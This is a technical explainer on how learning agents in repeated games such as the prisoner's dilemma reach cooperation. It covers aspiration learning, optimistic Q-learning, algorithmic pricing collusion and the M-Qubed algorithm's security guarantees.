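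In aspiration learning, each copy has a single expectation, while in Q-learning it has one for every action in every state. High starting values can have a similar effect in Q-learning.

### Aspiration learning

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, study a rule called the S-algorithm. Karandikar and colleagues formalised the original version in 1998 for a few two-player, two-action games, and Stimpson and Goodrich extended it in 2003 to any number of players and actions. A copy needs to know only its own actions and the payoffs it receives. It doesn't need to know that it has a partner.

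The copy starts with an aspiration level $A_0$ and a random action. If its payoff $r_t$ is at least $A_t$, it is satisfied and repeats the action. Otherwise it picks its next action at random, with equal chances for all of them. After every round, it moves its aspiration towards the payoff it has just received:

$$A_{t+1} = \lambda A_t + (1-\lambda)\, r_t$$

The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration changes. The table shows a possible run in the 2005 prisoner's dilemma, where both copies start with an aspiration of 5, the highest payoff in the game. Here $\lambda$ is 0.8, which is low enough for the changes to show within a few rounds.

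| Round | Aspirations | Moves | Payoffs | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00, 5.00 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 2 | 4.20, 4.20 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | Second copy |
| 3 | 3.36, 4.36 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 4 | 2.89, 3.69 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 5 | 2.51, 3.15 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | Neither |
| 6 | 2.21, 2.72 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | Both |

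In round 2, the second copy exploits the first and is satisfied, but this cannot last because the first copy got 0 and so keeps choosing at random. Its defection in round 3 cuts the second copy's payoff to 1. By round 6, both aspirations lie between 1 and 3, where mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both. Their aspirations then rise towards 3 without passing it, so they cooperate forever. If both copies had started at 0.5, the mutual defection in round 1 would have satisfied them and they would have kept defecting.

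A slow decline matters because the copies need time to cooperate in the same round by chance. Suppose both aspirations are between 1 and 3 and neither copy is satisfied. The next round brings mutual cooperation with probability ¼, mutual defection with probability ¼, and exploitation with probability ½. After exploitation, the victim defects with probability ½, which leaves both copies dissatisfied again. If $x$ is the expected number of rounds until mutual cooperation from the first situation and $y$ the number from the second, then

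$$x = 1 + \tfrac14 x + \tfrac12 y, \qquad y = 1 + \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y$$

which gives $x = 8$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, five payoffs of 0 in a row are enough to take an aspiration from 3 to below 1, where defection becomes satisfactory. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the value in most of Crandall and Goodrich's experiments, it takes 110. The copies therefore have much longer than they are likely to need.

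The same reasoning applies to other games. If one outcome gives every player a higher payoff than another, the players' aspirations fall to the level of the better outcome first. The worse outcome can satisfy everyone only after the better one has been acceptable for some time, and that time is longer when aspirations fall slowly. DiGiovanni and Zell explain that the learning rate therefore controls the probability that the copies miss every efficient outcome.

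### What aspiration learning can and cannot reach

To turn this argument into a theorem, Crandall and Goodrich look for a region of aspirations with three properties: at least one outcome satisfies every player, every such outcome is nearly Pareto efficient, and the players still have some chance of reaching one. The first two properties hold together somewhere in every game. The third can fail if one player becomes satisfied too early and stops searching. Crandall and Goodrich show that every two-player game has a suitable region, as do most larger games. Among random games with three players, two actions and ten possible payoffs, only 0.38% lacked one.

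The copies still have to enter that region, and high initial expectations usually lead them there. In tests of 200,000 rounds, aspiration learners that started out expecting their highest possible payoff reached the best outcome in the stag hunt. Q-learning and two other methods settled on the safe outcome, which pays half as much. In Chicken, the aspiration learners found the outcome in which both yield, while under the other methods one copy usually held firm and the other yielded. In 50 random games with five actions per player, the aspiration learners settled within about 100 rounds, while the other methods were still changing after 15,000.

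Setting initial aspirations as high as possible can also backfire. In a game that Crandall and Goodrich designed to show this, the row player gets 88 from its first action whatever its partner does. The best outcome gives the row player 100 and the column player 75, and requires the row player's second action. If both copies start with aspirations of 100, the row player's falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. The row player then tries its first action, is satisfied and never switches. Copies with random starting aspirations sometimes avoided this outcome, because the column player's aspiration could start low enough.

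The S-algorithm also cannot learn to take turns, because it recognises only single outcomes as satisfactory. In Shapley's game, the copies therefore keep choosing at random and average ⅓ each, instead of the ½ they would get by taking turns. Crandall and Goodrich still count this as efficient, because they compare average payoffs only with the game's individual outcomes, not with mixtures of them.

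An efficient result can still be unfair. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, one copy got 100 and the other 75 for the rest of the game. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they would alternate between the two outcomes. The copies cannot notice the inequality because neither sees the other's payoff.

Security is a more serious problem. An aspiration level gives more weight to recent payoffs than to old ones, so an opponent can manipulate it. Crandall and Goodrich give an example in which one action guarantees the learner at least 2, while the other yields 4 or −9. An opponent that can foresee the learner's moves lets it earn 3 from the safe action until a payoff of 2 no longer satisfies it. When the learner tries the other action, the opponent chooses the move that gives it −9. After the learner's aspiration has fallen and it has returned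 to the safe action, the opponent repeats the process.

A slower learning rate reduces the loss in this example but doesn't guarantee security in every game. In a version of the game with a third action, WoLF-PHC, a learning method by Bowling and Veloso, kept an aspiration learner with $\lambda = 0.99$ below the payoff the learner could have guaranteed itself. WoLF-PHC did this without seeing the learner's aspirations or moves in advance. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the aspiration learner earned more than that payoff.

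Crandall and Goodrich's modified version, SALT, is secure and does not depend on the starting aspiration. It occasionally resets its aspiration, favouring values that led to high payoffs after earlier resets. If the new value is no higher than the payoff it can guarantee itself with a single action, it plays that action until the next reset. They prove that SALT is secure in this sense against any opponent, although random strategies can guarantee more in games such as matching pennies.

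Larger groups of copies also have more trouble finding cooperation, because more of them have to randomly choose to cooperate at once. Ten dissatisfied copies choosing randomly between two actions will all cooperate in only one round out of 1,024 on average. DiGiovanni and Zell point out that the theoretical time to convergence grows exponentially with the number of players.

### What optimism means for Q-learning

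A Q-learner's initial table can play a role similar to an aspiration level, although the learner has no single such level. If the estimate for an action starts too high, the learner corrects it only by trying that action, so the estimate for an untried action stays high while the estimate for the current action falls toward its true value. The learner switches once the current action's estimate drops below the untried action's.

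*Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* (Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, 2011) compares two Q-learners that differed only in their initial estimates. The optimistic learner started every estimate at the highest discounted total the game allowed, and the other drew each estimate at random between zero and that maximum. Over twelve selected games, the optimistic learner averaged 0.597 and the random one 0.583. In random games where the players' interests conflicted, the averages were 0.811 and 0.800. The advantage was small, and these averages cover eleven partner algorithms, only one of which was a copy. The random estimates were also fairly optimistic, averaging half the maximum.

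The effect of high initial expectations depends on the agent's memory. Memoryless Q-learners have no fully cooperative equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so high initial values can only delay defection or lead to the partial cooperation described earlier. Bertrand and colleagues regard that partial cooperation as an artefact of having no memory. In Crandall and Goodrich's 2008 tests, memoryless Q-learners cooperated about 40% of the time in a two-player public-goods game and about 20% of the time with ten players.

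### From constant defection to Pavlov

With one round of memory, a fully cooperative strategy can be stable. For two players who share one table, Bertrand and colleagues look for fixed points, meaning tables that the learning rule leaves unchanged on average. The three fixed points are the equilibria from the first section: constant defection, grim trigger and Pavlov. Their theorem gives conditions under which copies that start with constant defection end with Pavlov.

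Let $Q(DD,C)$ be the estimate for cooperating after both players defected, and name the other estimates in the same way. Let $r_{CC}$ and $r_{DD}$ be the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The main conditions are

$$\frac{r_{DD}}{1-\gamma} < Q(DD,C) < \frac{r_{DD}+\gamma r_{CC}}{1-\gamma^2} < Q(CC,C) < \frac{r_{CC}}{1-\gamma}$$

$Q(DD,D)$ must also start below $Q(CC,C)$. The three fractions are, in order, the values of defecting forever, of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation (starting with defection), and of cooperating forever.

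In their experiments, Bertrand and colleagues set the incentive to cooperate, $g$, to 1.8 and the discount factor to 0.6. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3.6, and mutual defection gives each 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3.8, and the cooperator gets 1.8. The dilemma is mild, since defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.2 more than cooperating. The three values in the conditions are 5, 6.5 and 9.

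Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the copies never explore, and both have just defected. Let the estimates start at $Q(DD,D) = 7$, $Q(DD,C) = 6$, $Q(CC,D) = 8.5$ and $Q(CC,C) = 8$, with defection also ahead in the two remaining states. The copies then go through three phases:

1. **Constant defection, rounds 1 to 17.** The only estimate that changes is $Q(DD,D)$, which falls from 7 towards 5. After 17 rounds it drops below 6, the untouched estimate for cooperating.
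2. **Lose-shift, rounds 18 to 21.** The copies now cooperate after mutual defection and defect after anything else, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. $Q(CC,D)$ falls towards 6.5. After two updates it is 7.99, just below the untouched $Q(CC,C)$.
3. **Pavlov, from round 22.** The copies cooperate after mutual defection and after mutual cooperation. $Q(CC,C)$ rises from 8 towards 9, so nothing makes them change again.

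The copies leave constant defection because it returns less than they expected, and they leave lose-shift for the same reason. If $Q(DD,C)$ had started at 4, $Q(DD,D)$ would have stopped at 5 and the copies would have defected forever. They cannot go straight from constant defection to grim trigger, because they would have to change how they act after mutual cooperation, which never occurs while they are defecting.

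The upper limits in the theorem are less important than the lower ones. Bertrand and colleagues suggest setting the initial values by letting the learner play at random first. For these payoffs, their formula then gives 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state, which breaks two of the upper limits. Calculating the updates without exploration shows that the learner still reaches Pavlov, after three rounds of defection and six of alternation. In Bertrand and colleagues' illustrations, however, runs that broke any of the conditions failed to reach Pavlov.

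### Exploration and neural networks

With exploration, a copy sometimes takes the action with the lower estimate, so chance can disturb each phase. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if the learning rate $\alpha$ and the exploration rate are small enough, the copies still reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" with high probability. The number of rounds needed is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so halving the learning rate roughly doubles it. This result does not guarantee full cooperation, because the copies may reach lose-shift, which alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Its average payoff is 2.8 per round, compared with 3.6 for full cooperation.

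Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of several combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. Cooperation was most likely when both rates were small, and it disappeared when the copies took the lower-valued action in 20% of their moves.

They explain that Pavlov is no longer a stable point at that rate. The general formula in their appendix suggests instead that Pavlov is still a fixed point but is easier to disrupt. Without exploration, a Pavlov player values cooperating after mutual cooperation 0.76 more than defecting. At 20% exploration, the advantage falls to about 0.12, so random errors in the estimates can easily make defecting look better. Constant defection has an advantage of 0.2 at either rate, so at 20% it is harder to dislodge than Pavlov.

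Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the table with a small neural network, whose initial estimates a designer cannot set directly. They trained the network against a random player for 500 iterations, which left it defecting in every state, and then had it play itself while its exploration rate fell from ½ to 0.01. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. It first learned to cooperate after a round in which it was exploited, then after rounds of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and finally returned to defecting after being exploited. The five runs show that cooperation can emerge without a hand-built table, but the theorem does not explain how it emerged here, because the network took a different route.

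### When the copies learn separately

In the theorem and in the neural-network experiment, both players use the same estimates, so they change their behaviour at the same moment when rewards fall short of those estimates. Copies with separate tables of estimates lack this coordination.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied separate learners with one round of memory and random initial values. The learners used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that values the next state by averaging the learner's estimates for the actions available there, weighted by how often it would take each one. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In one version of the game, a player who defected against a cooperator got 1.5, and the cooperator got −0.2.

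The researchers first removed the randomness from learning, so that each copy updated its estimates using the exact average effect of its partner's current strategy. With learning and exploration rates below 0.1, at most 40–50% of starting tables led to Pavlov. They then restored some randomness by having the copies update from batches of a few thousand observed rounds. The share of runs in Pavlov rose above 80%, and was close to 100% for many other settings.

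Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random errors help because they move learners away from constant defection and grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov. Grim trigger is particularly fragile because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation, and both players must then happen to cooperate in the same round to restore it. Pavlov players recover by themselves, since they both defect once and then both cooperate.

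This process takes much longer than the optimistic route. The learners needed around a million rounds when they updated after every round, and around 100,000 when they updated in batches. At one decision an hour, that would take about 114 years or 11 years. The shared-table example took only 21 rounds, but it depended on carefully chosen starting values and perfect coordination between the copies, so the difference isn't due to optimism alone.

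Meylahn and Schäfer tested whether starting values matter for separate Q-learners that never stop exploring. For each setting, they ran the learners from ten sets of starting values, including one with every estimate at the game's highest payoff and one with every estimate at the lowest. When learning and exploration rates were high enough, the share of 200 million rounds spent in each main strategy differed by less than five percentage points across the ten runs. With lower rates, different starting values could lead to different behaviour at the end. High initial estimates therefore have no lasting effect when learning and exploration rates are high enough, but at lower rates their effect can outlast any realistic period of use.

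What decides the long-run result is how easily errors can dislodge each strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer measure this by the smallest difference between the two estimates in any state. Without exploration, a constant defector would lose the difference between the payoff for mutual defection, $P$, and the victim's payoff, $S$, by cooperating once. If $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation and $T$ the payoff for betrayal, a Pavlov player who defects once gains $T - R$ now and loses $R - P$ in the next round. Pavlov is therefore the more stable strategy if

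$$\delta(R-P) - (T-R) > P-S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta > \frac{T+P-R-S}{R-P}$$

The condition for Pavlov to dominate is stricter than the condition for it to be an equilibrium, which requires only that the left side of the first inequality be positive. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Pavlov is an equilibrium when the discount factor exceeds ½, but the threshold for dominance is 1, so constant defection should dominate for any learner that discounts the future. Exploration raises the threshold for dominance, from 0.7 to about 0.9 in Barfuss and Meylahn's game at their exploration rate of 0.1. Their discount factor was 0.99, so the rule correctly predicts that Pavlov dominates.

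The rule is a heuristic, since it ignores the size of the errors and the learning rate, but it predicted well in simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. Its macro F1 score ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, where perfect classification scores 1 and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) also describes outcomes that depend sharply on the learning rate and discount factor, with separate regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection.

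An earlier simulation study, *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), related the cooperation rates of Q-learners with one round of memory to the evolutionary dynamics of grim trigger. Meylahn and Schäfer found almost no grim trigger in their own simulations, so even if it helps predict cooperation rates, it is not the strategy that sustains cooperation among learners that keep exploring.

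### Pricing algorithms

Sellers face a similar problem when they set prices repeatedly. Each can gain by undercutting the others, but all earn more if prices stay high. By 2015, according to Bertrand and colleagues, a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used automated pricing tools. Meylahn and Schäfer trace the simulation evidence back to Waltman and Kaymak in 2008, whose learners reached prices above the competitive level. In later studies by Calvano and colleagues in 2020 and Klein in 2021, Q-learners kept prices high and responded to price cuts in ways that resembled punishment.

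The gains can fall well short of those of a perfect cartel, as in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, where most profit gains were around 40%. A market has many possible prices, so sellers can stop at one that is only partly cooperative.

Bertrand and colleagues also cite evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017, and found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted them. This supports the idea that the gains come from interaction between algorithms, since a tool that only estimated demand better should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. We cannot tell from the study which strategies the algorithms had learned.

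### Learned punishment or a side effect of learning?

Economists disagree about why prices in the simulations stay high. One explanation is that the algorithms have learned that a price cut will bring retaliation. This kind of cooperation is stable because a seller that understood its rivals' strategies would still have no reason to undercut them. For example, in the shared-table game, a player that betrays a Pavlov partner gets 3.8 and then 2, which is worth 5.0 at a discount factor of 0.6, while two rounds of cooperation are worth 5.76.

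Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024), whose work Meylahn and Schäfer review, argue that the apparent punishments may be a side effect of how the algorithms learn. In many studies, the exploration rate falls towards zero during training, so the algorithms stop testing alternatives. High prices may then survive because no seller learns that undercutting would be profitable. The algorithms' responses to a price cut might be left over from an earlier stage of learning.

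For example, on the optimistic route to Pavlov, two players that share a table and never explore always make the same move. Neither ever defects while the other cooperates, so they never update their estimates for what to do after that happens. Pavlov's punishment, defecting after the players' moves differ, is left over from the constant defection they started with. It would work against a real deviation, but the copies haven't learned this. With exploration, their moves sometimes differ, and they have to test the response.

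Meylahn and Schäfer's results therefore provide better evidence for learned punishment, at least in a simple game. In their study, the exploration rate stays constant and each player has its own Q-table, yet Pavlov still dominates for many payoffs, so falling exploration can't be the only cause of cooperation among Q-learners. This doesn't settle what happened in the pricing studies, which involve many prices and often reduce exploration over time.

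What regulators could do depends on why prices are high. If high prices depend on algorithms that stop exploring too early, a rival that keeps experimenting could undercut those prices, but if the algorithms have learned effective punishments, experimentation may not be enough to bring prices down. Meylahn and Schäfer cite legal scholarship suggesting that algorithmic collusion of this kind is probably lawful under current antitrust law.

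Customers pay the higher price in either case, and they can lose more than the sellers gain. Suppose again that a product costs nothing to make and that demand at price $p$ is $1-p$. Moving from the competitive price of 0 to the monopoly price of ½ raises the sellers' total profit from 0 to ¼. The customers' surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from ½ to ⅛. Customers therefore lose ⅜, which is ⅛ more than the sellers gain, because some people no longer buy the product. At a profit gain of 40%, the price is about 0.11, the sellers gain 0.1 and the customers lose about 0.106. The total harm also depends on how long the price lasts, so Meylahn and Schäfer propose measuring collusion by the share of time algorithms spend charging high prices, rather than by how often they settle on them.

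## How can one learner be both safe and willing to compromise?

A learner looking for a good deal has to risk some losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy that tries cooperating before its partner does earns less than its maximin value in those rounds. If it gives up at the first loss, its partner has no time to respond, but if it never gives up, a hostile opponent can exploit it forever. The basic aspiration learner from the previous section often finds good outcomes with its copies but has no protection against such an opponent. Always playing the maximin strategy would protect it fully, but then it would never find a deal.

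Crandall and Goodrich introduced M-Qubed ("Max or Minimax Q-learning") in 2005 to combine the two abilities, and revised it in 2011. M-Qubed has access to its own payoffs and its partner's actions but not its partner's payoffs, so it can't calculate a bargain in advance or even determine whether the game has one. It searches optimistically for a good outcome, tracks how much payoff it has lost by searching, and switches permanently to its maximin strategy if the loss reaches a limit. The details below describe the 2011 version, in which payoffs range from 0 to 1.

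### Memory and estimates

Like other Q-learners, M-Qubed keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The state consists of both players' actions in the last $\omega$ rounds, where $\omega$ is usually 1. A two-action game then has four states, one for each outcome of the previous round, and eight estimates. This memory lets the learner discover that its actions affect what its partner does later. For example, if a partner tends to cooperate after mutual cooperation, the estimates for that state rise, and so do the estimates for actions that lead to it.

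M-Qubed uses the Q-learning update with one change. It values the new state $s'$ as Expected SARSA does, weighting the estimate for each action $b$ by the probability $\pi(s',b)$ of taking it:

$$V(s') = \sum_b \pi(s',b)\,Q(s',b)$$

Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimate instead, which is too high for a player that chooses at random. Suppose the payoffs in matching pennies are 0 and 1, the two estimates in the new state are 12 and 8, and the learner tosses a coin. Q-learning would value the state at 12, while M-Qubed would value it at 10, their average. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Crandall and Goodrich used, a coin-tosser's expected discounted payoff is 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10.

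### When to be predictable and when to be safe

Apart from some exploration, M-Qubed randomises only when it plays its maximin strategy. Otherwise it takes a single action with certainty. Crandall and Goodrich limit randomness this way because a partner can't easily recognise an offer from a player whose moves are partly random. But in a competitive game a predictable player loses, so the learner also needs a way to become unpredictable.

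M-Qubed's best-response rule makes this choice by comparing the highest estimate in the current state with $v/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted value of getting the maximin value $v$ forever. In the 2011 prisoner's dilemma, $v/(1-\gamma)$ is 4. If the highest estimate is larger, M-Qubed takes the corresponding action. Otherwise it plays its maximin strategy.

This rule is not safe, because the estimates describe a partner that may since have changed its behaviour. M-Qubed therefore also has a cautious rule, which depends on the payoffs it has actually received. If $\bar r(t)$ is its average payoff after $t$ rounds, its accumulated loss is

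$$L(t) = \max\left(0,\; t\left[v - \bar r(t)\right]\right)$$

A designer sets a tolerance, $L^{tol}$, for this loss. Under the cautious rule, the learner takes the highest-valued action until the loss reaches the tolerance, and plays the maximin strategy in every round after that.

In each round, M-Qubed follows the cautious rule with probability $\beta$ and the best-response rule otherwise. While the loss $L$ is below the tolerance $L^{tol}$, $\beta = (L/L^{tol})^{10}$. The tenth power keeps $\beta$ very small at first. It is about 0.001 when the loss is half the tolerance and 0.35 when the loss is 90% of it. Once the loss reaches the tolerance, $\beta$ stays at 1.

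The permanent switch guarantees the learner's safety. Crandall and Goodrich describe the learner's caution as taking effect gradually, but their formulas don't quite do that, because the cautious rule still picks the highest-valued action until the loss reaches the tolerance. Following that rule more often before then cannot make the learner play its maximin strategy any sooner.

### Optimism, exploration and the speed of learning

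Every estimate starts at $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20, the value of receiving the highest payoff in every round. As in the previous section, these high initial estimates make the copies abandon behaviour that returns less than they expected. *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall, 2005) describes M-Qubed as essentially an aspiration learner with many expectations instead of one.

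In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating forever is worth 12 to each copy, taking turns exploiting each other is worth about 10, and mutual defection is worth 4. As the estimates fall, mutual cooperation is the first outcome that can match them for both copies. Cooperation lasts only if betrayal looks worse than continuing to cooperate. A betrayal earns 1 now and leads to a new state with value $V$, so it is worth $1 + 0.95V$, which is below 12 only if $V$ is below about 11.6. The copies must therefore have learnt that betrayal leaves them in a slightly worse position than continued cooperation would.

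M-Qubed also makes random moves, but only when it appears to be stuck. It doesn't explore if it has recently visited a state whose estimate is close to the highest in the whole table, where "recently" means within the last four rounds in a two-action game. Otherwise it chooses at random with a small probability, which starts at 4% and halves by the time it has visited some state 1,000 times. If two copies keep defecting while their estimates for the state after mutual cooperation are still high, they will occasionally cooperate at random, which gives them a chance of reaching that state. Once they cooperate regularly, the random moves stop, so neither defects by accident.

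The learning rate has to match the loss tolerance. If the estimates fall too slowly, the tolerance may run out while the learner is still trying unrealistic plans. If they fall too fast, the copies may miss a good outcome before they have tried it properly. Crandall and Goodrich choose the rate so that the estimates should reach the maximin level at about the time the tolerance runs out. Their calculation assumes that each round costs the learner a small amount $\zeta$ relative to its maximin value and that it updates all its estimates equally often. They draw $\zeta$ at random between 0.05 and 0.1 and set the tolerance to $500\zeta$ times the number of estimates. With these settings, the size of the game cancels out of their formula:

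$$\alpha = \frac{1-\left(\dfrac{\zeta}{1-v+\zeta}\right)^{1/500}}{1-\gamma}$$

For the prisoner's dilemma, this gives a learning rate between 0.09 and 0.11. The learner needs time to update every estimate about 500 times, so the size of the game still determines how long it searches and how much it may lose.

| Actions per player | Rounds remembered | Estimates in the table | Loss tolerance | Rounds for 500 updates of each estimate |
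|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 200–400 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 800–1,600 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 675–1,350 | 13,500 |
| 5 | 1 | 125 | 3,125–6,250 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 2 | 3,125 | 78,125–156,250 | 1,562,500 |

These tolerances are large. In the two-action prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates against constant defection loses 0.2 per round, so it could keep cooperating for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds before the permanent switch.

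### The 2005 version

The original M-Qubed had the same kind of memory, updates and optimistic start, but no fixed tolerance. Its cautious rule compared the learner's average payoff since the first round with its maximin value. If the average was higher, the learner took its highest-valued action, and otherwise it played its maximin strategy. Crandall and Goodrich noted that this rule reacts slowly, because a long history of good payoffs hides recent losses and a poor start keeps the learner cautious for too long.

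The 2005 version learned how often to use this rule. It kept a score, starting at 0, that rose when the cautious rule earned more than the maximin value or the best-response rule earned less, and fell in the opposite cases. The learner always used the best-response rule when the score was 0 or below, and always used the cautious rule when it was 1 or above. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the published settings changed the score by only 0.0005 per round, so even if the learner lost every round, the score would take at least 2,000 rounds to rise from 0 to 1.

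A learner with this score could become bolder again when its partner improved, but M-Qubed stays cautious once its loss has reached the tolerance. If its partner becomes willing to cooperate only after that, both miss the chance to cooperate. M-Qubed might also fail to learn the best reply to a stationary opponent, because a run of unlucky exploratory moves could use up the tolerance. A higher tolerance makes this less likely but lets a hostile opponent inflict larger losses.

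### The security proof

The permanent switch made the security proof much simpler. The 2005 proof treated the running score as a random walk and had to show that it would cross 0 and 1 more and more rarely. The conference paper stated the necessary lemma without proof, and Crandall supplied an argument for it in his dissertation. The 2011 proof needs only four steps:

1. If the accumulated loss never reaches the tolerance, the learner's total payoff after $t$ rounds is less than $L^{tol}$ short of $tv$.
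2. If the loss does reach the tolerance, it was still below it one round earlier. No payoff is lower than 0, so a single round adds at most $v$. At the switch, the loss is therefore at most $L^{tol} + v$.
3. After the switch, the learner plays its maximin strategy and stops exploring. Its expected payoff is at least $v$ in every round, whatever the others do, so its expected total loss doesn't grow.
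4. In both cases, the expected average payoff after $t$ rounds is at least $v - (L^{tol}+v)/t$. The second term shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so the average payoff is at least $v$ in the long run.

The argument does not depend on the estimates or the learning rate. The only restriction on opponents is that they can't foresee the outcome of the learner's random choices. The guarantee is stronger than that of SALT, Crandall and Goodrich's secure aspiration learner, which guarantees only the payoff that a single action can secure.

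A long-run guarantee can take many rounds to become useful. With the highest tolerance in a two-action game, the bound comes within 0.01 of the maximin value after about 40,000 rounds. With five actions, this takes about 625,000 rounds, more than twice the length of the matches in Crandall and Goodrich's experiments.

Crandall and Goodrich tested the protection in rock, paper, scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The opponent, a "seer", was given M-Qubed's strategy in every round, so it could beat any predictable move but couldn't predict a random one. M-Qubed's payoffs, averaged over 200 trials, started near 0 and reached the maximin value of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds. This delay is consistent with M-Qubed's settings. A three-action learner that loses every round falls 0.5 points further behind the maximin value each time, so it takes between 1,350 and 2,700 rounds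 to use up its tolerance, and longer if it wins or draws some. It never recovers these losses. A learner that falls 1,000 points behind and then earns 0.5 per round has averaged 0.4 after 10,000 rounds.

Crandall and Goodrich also ran three weakened versions against the seer:

- The first never played the maximin strategy, and the seer exploited it for the whole game.
- Another used only the best-response rule. It learned to play its maximin strategy most of the time, but its estimates sometimes rose too high and it returned to a predictable action. Its average stayed below 0.5 throughout.
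- The last also used only the best-response rule, and valued the next state by its highest estimate, as Q-learning does. Its estimates were less accurate, so the seer exploited it more often.

### What the copies achieved

Crandall and Goodrich compared M-Qubed in self-play with four other learners in ten chosen games: Sarsa with random starting estimates, GIGA-WoLF, a randomised form of fictitious play, and CoLF, a variant of Q-learning whose learning rate depends on whether its payoffs have changed suddenly. Each learner played only against copies of itself, and each copy learned separately. The scores cover the last 10,000 of 300,000 rounds.

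In self-play, M-Qubed's average level of compromise was close to 1 in nine of the ten games. Each of the other learners had a significantly lower average over all ten (p < 0.001). None of the ten was a constant-sum game, where the average score can't distinguish one learner from another. In matching pennies, for example, two copies' payoffs always add up to the same total, so their average level of compromise is 1 whatever they do.

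An average close to 1 could still hide some unequal deals. Crandall's dissertation reports 50 runs of each game for the 2005 version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies settled on permanent mutual cooperation in 48 runs. In another run, they took turns exploiting each other and averaged 2.5 each. In the remaining run, they alternated between cooperating and a round in which one copy always exploited the other, so the exploiter averaged 4 and the other 1.5. The copies also learned to both yield in Chicken, and they averaged ½ each in Shapley's game, which copies of the basic aspiration learner cannot do.

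Crandall also tried a three-player game in which each player divides its resources between itself and the group. With three actions, the copies gave everything to the group in almost all runs. Their payoffs fell slightly as he increased the number of actions to six.

Crandall and Goodrich also tested M-Qubed in random games with two to five actions, using 50 games of each size in each class, and it again scored close to 1. In common-interest games, it did significantly better than Sarsa, GIGA-WoLF and CoLF, but not significantly better than randomised fictitious play (p = 0.357). In games with conflicting interests, it did significantly better than every learner except CoLF (p = 0.592). M-Qubed's advantage was therefore smaller in random games than in the chosen ones, where it gained most from its willingness to take risks.

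### Action shadowing

M-Qubed's largest leads were in the stag hunt and the Security game, a rescaled version of the game from the previous section in which the row player's safe action can keep the pair from the best outcome. In both games, the other learners suffered from action shadowing, meaning they estimated a low value for an action that can lead to the best outcome because its other outcomes are bad.

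In the 2011 stag hunt, the risky action yields 1 if both players take it and 0 to a player who takes it alone. The safe action yields 0.75 if the partner takes the risky one and 0.5 if both play safe. Against a partner that chooses at random, the risky action averages 0.5 and the safe one 0.625. The risky action is better only if the partner takes it with a probability above ⅔, compared with ⅞ in the 2005 version. Two learners that begin by trying both actions equally often will therefore come to prefer the safe one. As each plays safe more often, the risky action becomes even less attractive to the other.

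M-Qubed's optimistic start works against this. If both copies take the risk in successive rounds, the estimate for doing so again stays at 20, because 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20. Playing safe together is worth only 10, so the estimates for that state fall. The state after joint risk-taking keeps its high estimates until the copies reach it and do badly there, which gives them a reason to return to it. If they stay away too long, the exploration rule adds random moves that may take them back.

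### The Offset game and longer memory

The exception among the ten games was the Offset game, in which each player either gives or takes. If exactly one player takes, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both take or both give, both get 0. A player can guarantee itself only 0, and the Nash bargaining solution is to alternate who takes, which gives each player an average of ½.

In most of Crandall's runs with one round of memory, one copy kept taking and the other played at random. The first had an average payoff of about ½ and the second about 0. In such a run, their levels of compromise are 1 and 0.67, an average of 0.83. The cautious rule doesn't help the second copy, because its maximin value is also 0, so it never records a loss.

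One round of memory is enough for a copy to take turns, since it only has to take after its partner has won and give after it has won itself. Crandall explains that the copies have difficulty learning this pattern together. With one round of memory, each outcome is a single state, and both copies' estimates for that state must favour the right actions at the same time. If one copy starts to take after its own win, they stop taking turns.

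Two rounds of memory split each of these states into four, according to what happened in the round before. This gives the copies several chances to find a matching pair of actions and more ways to divide the gains evenly. When each copy follows a fixed rule based on one round, an outcome can occur only once in a repeating cycle, so strict alternation is the only even and efficient pattern. With two rounds, one copy can also win twice in a row and then let the other win twice. In Crandall's tests with two or three rounds of memory, both copies averaged close to ½ in most runs. Crandall and Goodrich later confirmed that longer memory solved the problem and found that it also solved it for Sarsa.

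Shapley's game also requires taking turns, yet M-Qubed learned to do so with one round of memory. A likely reason is that each player has three winning outcomes in Shapley's game, so the copies can find many alternating patterns, whereas each player has only one in the Offset game.

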